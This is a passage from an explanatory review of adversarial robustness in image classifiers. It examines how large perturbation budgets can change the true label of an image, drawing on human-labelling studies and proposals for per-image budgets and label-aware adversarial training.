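ImageNet's thousand narrow classes make human judgements even harder. Elsayed and colleagues merged classes because ordinary people may not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever, so their study provides little evidence of how often a perturbation changes ImageNet's narrow labels.

### Replaced objects and printed patterns

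Larger budgets can allow edits that completely change a photograph's content. To show this, Tramèr and colleagues edited two ImageNet pictures, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple (an L2 change of 19) and a hermit crab with a strawberry (a change of 22). Beside each edited picture, they printed the original with almost invisible random noise of the same L2 size.

L2 distance allows this because it adds up the squared changes over the whole image, so replacing one small object can produce the same distance as adding faint noise to all 150,528 values. If the colour values inside the object change by about 0.3 on average, an L2 budget of 19 covers around 1,340 pixels, a square of about 37 by 37. That square is less than 3% of the picture, but it can contain the whole bird. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same problem must arise in any dataset with small objects.

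A pineapple is clearly different from a goldfinch, so the label change didn't need a panel to confirm it. But the examples don't show how many ImageNet pictures contain an object small enough to replace with an L2 change of this size. They also lie far outside the standard L-infinity budget of 4/255. Both changes are more than three times the largest L2 change that budget permits, and it doesn't allow any pixel value in a replaced object to change by 0.3.

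An L-infinity budget rules out pasting in a new object, but it allows a faint pattern over the whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Since "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class, both labels are arguably valid. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect. The example is again an illustration, and it uses four times the standard budget. Whether the label changes depends on whether people would describe the result as a cat or as a curtain with a cat on it.

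### Why robust models produce more convincing changes

Most of the perturbations in the studies of small shifts came from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary and robust networks. The researchers perturbed Restricted ImageNet pictures using four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine classes it belonged to.

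Attacks of L2 size 30 had almost no effect on people when guided by the ordinary network, but when guided by the network trained at epsilon 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original class. The images, the size of the change and the task were the same, so the difference must come from the guiding network.

The 90% alone could mean that the attack had made the pictures unrecognisable, so Gaziv and colleagues also tried to move each picture towards a class chosen in advance. People reported the intended class about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target class didn't work under the same limit on the change. The targeted attack also worked on ordinary photographs from the internet and social media, where people reported the intended class 55% of the time.

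This effect is much stronger than the small biases in the omelette experiment. People had nine choices, including the original class, and most of their answers matched one new class. Viewing time doesn't seem to explain the result, because the attacks worked about equally well at 100 and 800 milliseconds. But even 800 milliseconds is short, and participants couldn't answer "none of these", so some of the 60% may be guesses about strange-looking pictures.

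Tsipras and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. An attack follows the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would affect the network's error. When they plotted these gradients, those of an ordinary network looked like noise, while those of a robust network followed the edges and shapes that people notice. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, so it has to rely on features that such changes can't easily remove, and people seem to use many of these features too.

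For example, suppose a faulty scanner gives every nine-pixel L a top-right pixel of 0.02 instead of 0. An ordinary network could learn to recognise an L by that pixel alone. An attacker could then make the network classify an I as an L by raising that pixel by 0.02, and people would not notice the change.

A network trained with a budget of 0.3 can't rely on that pixel, because the attacker can easily add or remove the difference, so it has to use the bottom stroke instead. To make this network classify the image as "L", the attacker must draw much of that stroke, and at some point people will see an L too. An attack on the ordinary network with the same large budget doesn't need to draw anything people would recognise.

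Real photographs have many weak cues of this kind, as Prach and Lampert found in CIFAR-10. An attack on an ordinary network can change those cues without altering the shapes people rely on.

Attacks can become more meaningful to people even without robust training. Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations looked more like the intended class when the attack had to fool more networks at once. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two kinds of ordinary network. People responded more to perturbations from the kind that relied more on shape, and those perturbations also contained stronger edges. In both cases, the attack probably depended less on quirks of a single network and more on features that people also use.

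A larger adversarial training budget didn't always strengthen the effect. Gaziv and colleagues found that the network trained with a budget of 3 changed people's answers most efficiently, followed by the one trained at 10, while the one trained at 1 was much less effective. To shift their answers equally, people needed a change about twice as large as a similar robust network did, so the network's features only partly match theirs.

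If people still recognise a photograph after an attack on an ordinary network, that attack preserved the label, but an attack of the same size on a robust network might not. The few errors at 16/255 in the reassuring studies therefore can't prove that this budget is safe. The problem may also grow as models improve, because attacks on more robust networks tend to produce more images that people misread. The share of invalid CIFAR-10 images, 7.27% for the model people checked, could be higher for the best current model.

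The study by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that changes within the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 probably don't often make people see a dog as a bird. Even with the most effective network, the attack needed an L2 change of about 9 before people chose the intended class more than 10% of the time, and changes within 4/255 have an L2 size of at most 6.1. The attack might do better if it could aim for whichever class was easiest, and narrow classes could be more fragile than the nine broad ones in the study.

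The table compares the studies. Its last column lists a label as changed only if people saw another class, and shows where a study measured something else.

| Dataset | Budget | Who judged | Share of labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Three researchers, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge (Bartoldson and colleagues) | About 2.8% of the test set; 7.3% invalid in total |
| CIFAR-10 | 25/255 | Online participants (Sharif and colleagues) | People reliably fooled, according to Tramèr and colleagues |
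| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | No panel; interpolations by Tsipras and colleagues | Examples only |
| Photographs similar to ImageNet | 2/255 to 16/255 | About 390 people per experiment (Veerabadran and colleagues) | Few errors at 16/255; a bias of 3 to 7 points in forced choices |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | No panel; pattern by Co and colleagues | One example |
| ImageNet, broad classes | 32/255 | 38 people, about 70 milliseconds (Elsayed and colleagues) | More errors in brief viewing; label generally unchanged with unlimited time |
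| ImageNet | L2 of 19 and 22 | No panel; edits by Tramèr and colleagues | Two examples, both changed |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary network | L2 of 30 | Online participants, 200 milliseconds (Gaziv and colleagues) | Almost none |
| Restricted ImageNet, robust network | L2 of 30 | Online participants, 200 milliseconds (Gaziv and colleagues) | About 90% of answers left the original class; about 60% reached a chosen one |

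## Proposals for budgets and training that respect the label

A smaller budget can prevent an attacker from changing what people see in an image, but it also excludes harmless changes that a good classifier should withstand. Researchers have therefore tried setting a separate budget for each image, letting the correct label change inside the ball, and training on more varied images.

### Why no single budget suits every image

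Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the human oracle O if every image is closer to all the others in its class than to any image outside it. For any images x and x₁ that people put in one class, and any x₂ that they don't,

**dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)**

A distance is misaligned if it breaks this rule anywhere. L-infinity distance breaks it on the nine-pixel letters, because the faint L is as close to the original I as the hazy I is. It also breaks the rule on MNIST. Two handwritten 3s nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so they are about 1 apart, but a change of 0.4 is often enough to turn a 3 into another digit.

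Suppose the rule fails around an image x. The closest image of another valid class, x₂, is at the class-change distance ε\*(x), and some image x₁ of the original class is at least as far away. No budget can then prevent errors on both x₁ and x₂. If the budget is below ε\*(x), x₁ lies outside the ball, so a model can pass the robustness test and still misclassify x₁. If the budget is ε\*(x) or more, x₂ lies inside the ball, so a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball misclassifies x₂.

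A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfectly aligned one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Suppose someone had an aligned distance for digits. They could choose one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example. If people read the new image as a 3, alignment guarantees that the example 3 is closer than the other nine, so the answer is always right. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier f could define

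**dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise**

Images of the same class are then 0 apart and images of different classes are 1 apart, so this distance is aligned.

The lemma means that nobody can expect to get the classifier more easily by building the ideal distance first. A conservative budget is still possible, even with a badly misaligned distance. An aligned distance has to rank every pair of images correctly, however far apart they are, while a safe budget only has to be below ε\*(x) for nearly all the images in a test. With such a budget, however, the test no longer covers harmless changes outside the ball, such as the hazy I at a budget of 0.3.

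### Smaller fixed budgets

Finding a conservative budget requires human editors to test it. If editors tried to change the true labels of 300 randomly chosen digits within some budget and failed every time, we could be 95% confident that they would succeed on fewer than about 1% of digits, although a more skilled editor might succeed more often. The MNIST study has no results below 0.3, so we can't use it to find such a budget.

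Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) chose a smaller budget for SVHN in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They put the limit of imperceptible changes at 4/255, half the budget that Yang and colleagues used, and supported this with example images.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give a rule for choosing a fixed budget. The rule uses Φ(r), the share of the data within distance r of a point where the output of a classifier with the highest possible accuracy changes. If Φ(r) is 2%, that classifier's robust error at budget r is within two percentage points of the lowest any classifier could have, and any classifier with the lowest robust error is within two points of the highest possible accuracy.

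Exceeding the limit even slightly can sharply raise the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve. The crisp I and the crisp L are 1 apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists at any budget below 0.5. Just above 0.5, the balls around the two letters overlap, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. A model that always answers "I" then has the lowest possible robust error, although it gets half of the unaltered letters wrong.

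Chowdhury and Urner measure Φ with the nearest-class rule, so a budget that passes could still allow changes that make people see a different digit. But they note that their results also hold for other classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, and people's labels come close to that accuracy on MNIST. If we use people's labels, Φ(0.3) is at least about 14% by the stricter count of changed digits, so the guarantee is too loose to be much use. The guarantee also covers only accuracy on unaltered data, so it can't ensure that the most robust classifier agrees with people about altered images.

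Training can do harm even at a safe budget. Networks trained at budgets below 0.1 still recognised fewer of the changed digits than an undefended network did. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that robustness to norm-bounded attacks "may be inherently futile" as a route to resisting arbitrary adversarial examples. A conservative budget could still achieve the more modest goal of making a benchmark's labels correct for nearly all images.

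### A budget for each image

A fixed budget small enough to preserve the labels of the most fragile images will be needlessly small for the rest. Contrast may partly explain why some images tolerate larger perturbations than others. Addepalli and colleagues show low-contrast images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN that seem to change class at budgets where high-contrast images do not. This fits the arithmetic for MNIST, since a smaller perturbation can hide a faint stroke than a bright one.

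*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, adjusts each image's budget during training. After a warm-up with one budget for all images, the procedure attacks each image at its own current budget. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) says that the budget then grows by a constant factor if the attack fails and shrinks by a constant factor if it succeeds.

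Under this rule, an attack succeeds if it fools the model, and no person checks the image. The simple classifier answers "L" when the two right-hand pixels of the bottom row add up to more than 1, so an attack on the I succeeds only when the budget exceeds 0.5. If the classifier stayed the same, the I's budget would settle near 0.5, even though people see an L from 0.35. A model that misses real changes of class therefore gets larger budgets, which train it to keep missing them.

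Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues, instead tries to move the model's decision boundary away from each image:

**min over θ of Σ max{0, d_max − d(x)} + β Σ Loss(x)**

The first sum covers images that the model classifies correctly, and d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point where the model's answer is wrong. The second sum, weighted by β, covers the images it misclassifies. Moving the boundary beyond d_max does not improve the objective further, so d_max works much like a fixed budget. If d_max is larger than an image's class-change distance, the model can still learn to keep predicting the original class after the true class has changed.

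*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training under strong attacks such as AutoAttack. The paper's own method uses preset formulas to assign budgets without extra computation, and gives much larger budgets to images that are already hard to attack. Those could include images whose true class can already be changed without changing the model's prediction. Like the other two methods, it sets budgets from the model's behaviour, without human checks.

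Chowdhury and Urner set each example's budget to a fraction c of its distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most one half, the balls around examples with different labels cannot overlap.

Their illustration has two pairs of points, each with one point from each class. The left pair is 0.2 apart and the right pair is 1.1 apart. The left pair limits a fixed budget to at most 0.1, and a classifier that is robust at 0.1 may still put its boundary very close to a point in the right pair. With c at one half, each point in the right pair gets a budget of 0.55.

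To test the idea, they added random points from each ball to the training data of small neural networks. On an invented dataset of wavy lines, the error on unaltered points fell from 10.4% to 3.8%, compared with 7.1% for the best fixed radius. On six small real datasets, including flower measurements and medical records, the adaptive version had the lowest error or tied for it. None of these datasets contains images, and random points are a much weaker test than a deliberate attack. For training, they set c to two thirds, which is above the limit of one half that rules out overlap. Chowdhury and Urner also argue for locally adaptive budgets in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

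The average distances that Yang and colleagues measured, 0.990 for MNIST and 0.479 for CIFAR-10, indicate what such budgets would look like for images.

| Fraction c | Average budget, MNIST | Average budget, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.495 | 0.240 (61/255) |
| 1/4 | 0.248 | 0.120 (31/255) |
| 1/10 | 0.099 | 0.048 (12/255) |

At one half, the average MNIST budget is above 0.4, the size at which people read most of the hand-edited digits as different digits, and the CIFAR-10 budget is nearly twice the 32/255 that Tsipras and colleagues used to turn one class into another. At one tenth, the MNIST budget is probably safe for most digits, but the CIFAR-10 budget is still one and a half times the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

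A study with human participants could find a suitable fraction for each dataset. But the budgets would still tend to shrink as the dataset grew, even though people would see the same thing in each image.

### Letting the correct answer vary inside the ball

Another approach keeps the ball and changes the answer that counts as correct inside it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, by Pang, Lin and colleagues, proposes a measure called SCORE, for self-consistent robust error:

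**SCORE(f) = E [ max over x′ in the ball of D( p(y|x′), f(x′) ) ]**

Here p(y|x′) gives the true probability of each label for the altered image, f(x′) gives the model's probabilities, and D measures how far apart they are. The usual error compares f(x′) with p(y|x), the true probabilities for the original image. If the true probabilities vary at all within a ball, even a model that matches them everywhere has a nonzero usual error. Pang and colleagues call this a paradox and say it partly causes the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

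Nobody knows p(y|x′) for real images, so they can't minimise SCORE directly. But they prove that if D obeys the triangle inequality,

**|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C**

where C is the largest change in the true probabilities within a ball, averaged over images. Reducing the usual error at first lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error is below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit, because the model is now varying less than the true labels do. In a toy problem where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached roughly that value.

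If every image has one true label and each answer is either right or wrong, C is the share of images whose class can change within the budget. The inequality then gives the same upper bound on robust accuracy as the human study of MNIST.

Pang and colleagues tested a much more conventional training method. The model still learns to give the original image's answer throughout the ball, but they replace the usual logarithmic loss with squared error. If the ball contains a faint L, the logarithmic loss on it grows without limit as the model becomes more certain of "L", while the squared error never exceeds 2. Squared error therefore still penalises the correct answer, but less severely.

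Ordinary accuracy improved more than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, squared error with a cap on the loss raised the accuracy of a small TRADES network from 81.47% to 83.75%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 49.14% to 49.57%. For a much larger network trained with a million generated images, accuracy rose from 86.94% to 88.57% and robust accuracy from 63.58% to 63.74%.

In these tests, Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label never changes inside the ball, so their scoring matches the usual formula. The results are evidence that squared error is a better loss at the standard budget. They don't show whether the networks recognise a new class, because testing that would require people to label the altered images.

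More recent training methods don't necessarily revise the target. Of the two 2026 methods discussed earlier, SORA starts from the standard objective. AD-CERT's target could in principle vary within the epsilon ball, but it comes from a network that has learned to keep the original label there, and the procedure doesn't use human labels for the attacked images.

### Separating harmless changes from changes of class

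Addepalli and colleagues wanted CIFAR-10 models to withstand harmless changes of up to 16/255, twice the standard budget, and accepted that some changes of that size alter the class. Raising only the budget in standard adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.12% to 64.93%. They think accuracy fell because the model is trained to give contradictory answers, such as "frog" for an altered frog that partly resembles a deer.

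Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), raises the budget gradually and trains in roughly the usual way until the budget reaches 12/255. For the last quarter of the training, it alternates between two kinds of altered image. To produce changes that should preserve the class, the attack maximises

**Loss(x′, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x′)**

LPIPS measures visual difference using a neural network's internal features, and it matches people's judgements of similarity fairly well. Subtracting it steers the attack towards images that fool the model but still look like the original. The model learns to give these images the same answer as the original.

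To produce changes that may alter the class, the method uses an ordinary attack without the LPIPS term. The target is then a mixture,

**α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x″)**

where f(x) is the model's prediction for the original and f(x″) is its prediction for a version altered at least as much as the training image. Suppose the model gives the original a 90% probability of being a frog and 10% of being a deer, but gives the more heavily altered version 20% and 80%. With α at 0.5, the target is 55% frog and 45% deer, so the model doesn't have to remain certain that it sees a frog.

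Both steps use a network as a substitute for people. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS with a standard network couldn't distinguish the two kinds of change, so they calculate it from an averaged copy of the model they are training. The distance is useful only if the classifier behind it is already good, which is the difficulty the lemma describes. The mixture has a similar weakness, because the target remains "frog" if the model still classifies the more heavily altered picture as a frog. On CIFAR-10, attacks on robust models often produce changes that people notice too, so the substitute may work reasonably well there, but a digit model that ignores faint strokes would probably continue to ignore them.

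The table compares the method with AWP, a strong earlier form of adversarial training, on the same large network. The attacks in the last column work by trial and error instead of following the model's gradients. Addepalli and colleagues use them at 16/255 because they judge that these attacks usually preserve the image's class.

| Method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Trial-and-error attacks, 16/255 |
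|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

Separating the two kinds of change seems to recover accuracy on unaltered images that would otherwise be lost with a large budget, but it doesn't seem to produce the gain at 16/255. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the LPIPS term and the mixture on a smaller network, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, while robust accuracy at 16/255 against Square, one of the trial-and-error attacks, rose slightly, from 31.16% to 32.01%. Other parts of the method, such as the gradual increase in the budget, probably account for the extra robustness.

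Addepalli and colleagues say that an ideal model would give the new label whenever an image's class changes. They don't evaluate this because altered images are difficult to label, so they don't report how often their model agrees with people. Their indirect evidence is that their method's advantage over AWP is larger on high-contrast images, which are less likely to change class. They justify ordinary training up to 12/255 by calling such changes imperceptible. Elsewhere, they put the limit for imperceptible changes at 8/255, and people misread some CIFAR-10 images even at that level.

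### More varied training digits

Tramèr and colleagues used people's labels to test a remedy. To make MNIST's training digits more varied, they rotated and shifted each digit in ten random ways, ran a 40-step attack within the budget on each version, and kept the version that fooled the network most.

A rotated or shifted digit may line up closely with a digit of another class. A network that gives the same answer throughout a wide ball around each image will get some of these digits wrong. As expected, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew. At budgets of 0.25 and above, training succeeded only when the budget started at 0.2 and rose by 0.05 every five passes through the data.

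On the images that people had read as a new digit at an epsilon of 0.4, networks trained on the varied digits agreed with people more often than networks trained without them. But those trained at large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

Because people supplied the labels, this is more direct evidence than the results on photographs. But it probably comes from the same 37 images as the main comparison at 0.4, so small differences between networks mean little. The rotations and shifts also resemble those used in the automated attack, so the improvement might be smaller on digits that someone has edited by hand.

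Rotating or shifting a digit also doesn't produce the faint strokes that many of the changed images contain. A more direct remedy would be to add digits with faint strokes to the training set and have people label them. At a budget of 0.4, though, training would then give some images conflicting labels. A faint 5 made from a 3 would be labeled "5" as a training image and "3" as part of the ball around the original, so the ball around the 3 would have to shrink as well.
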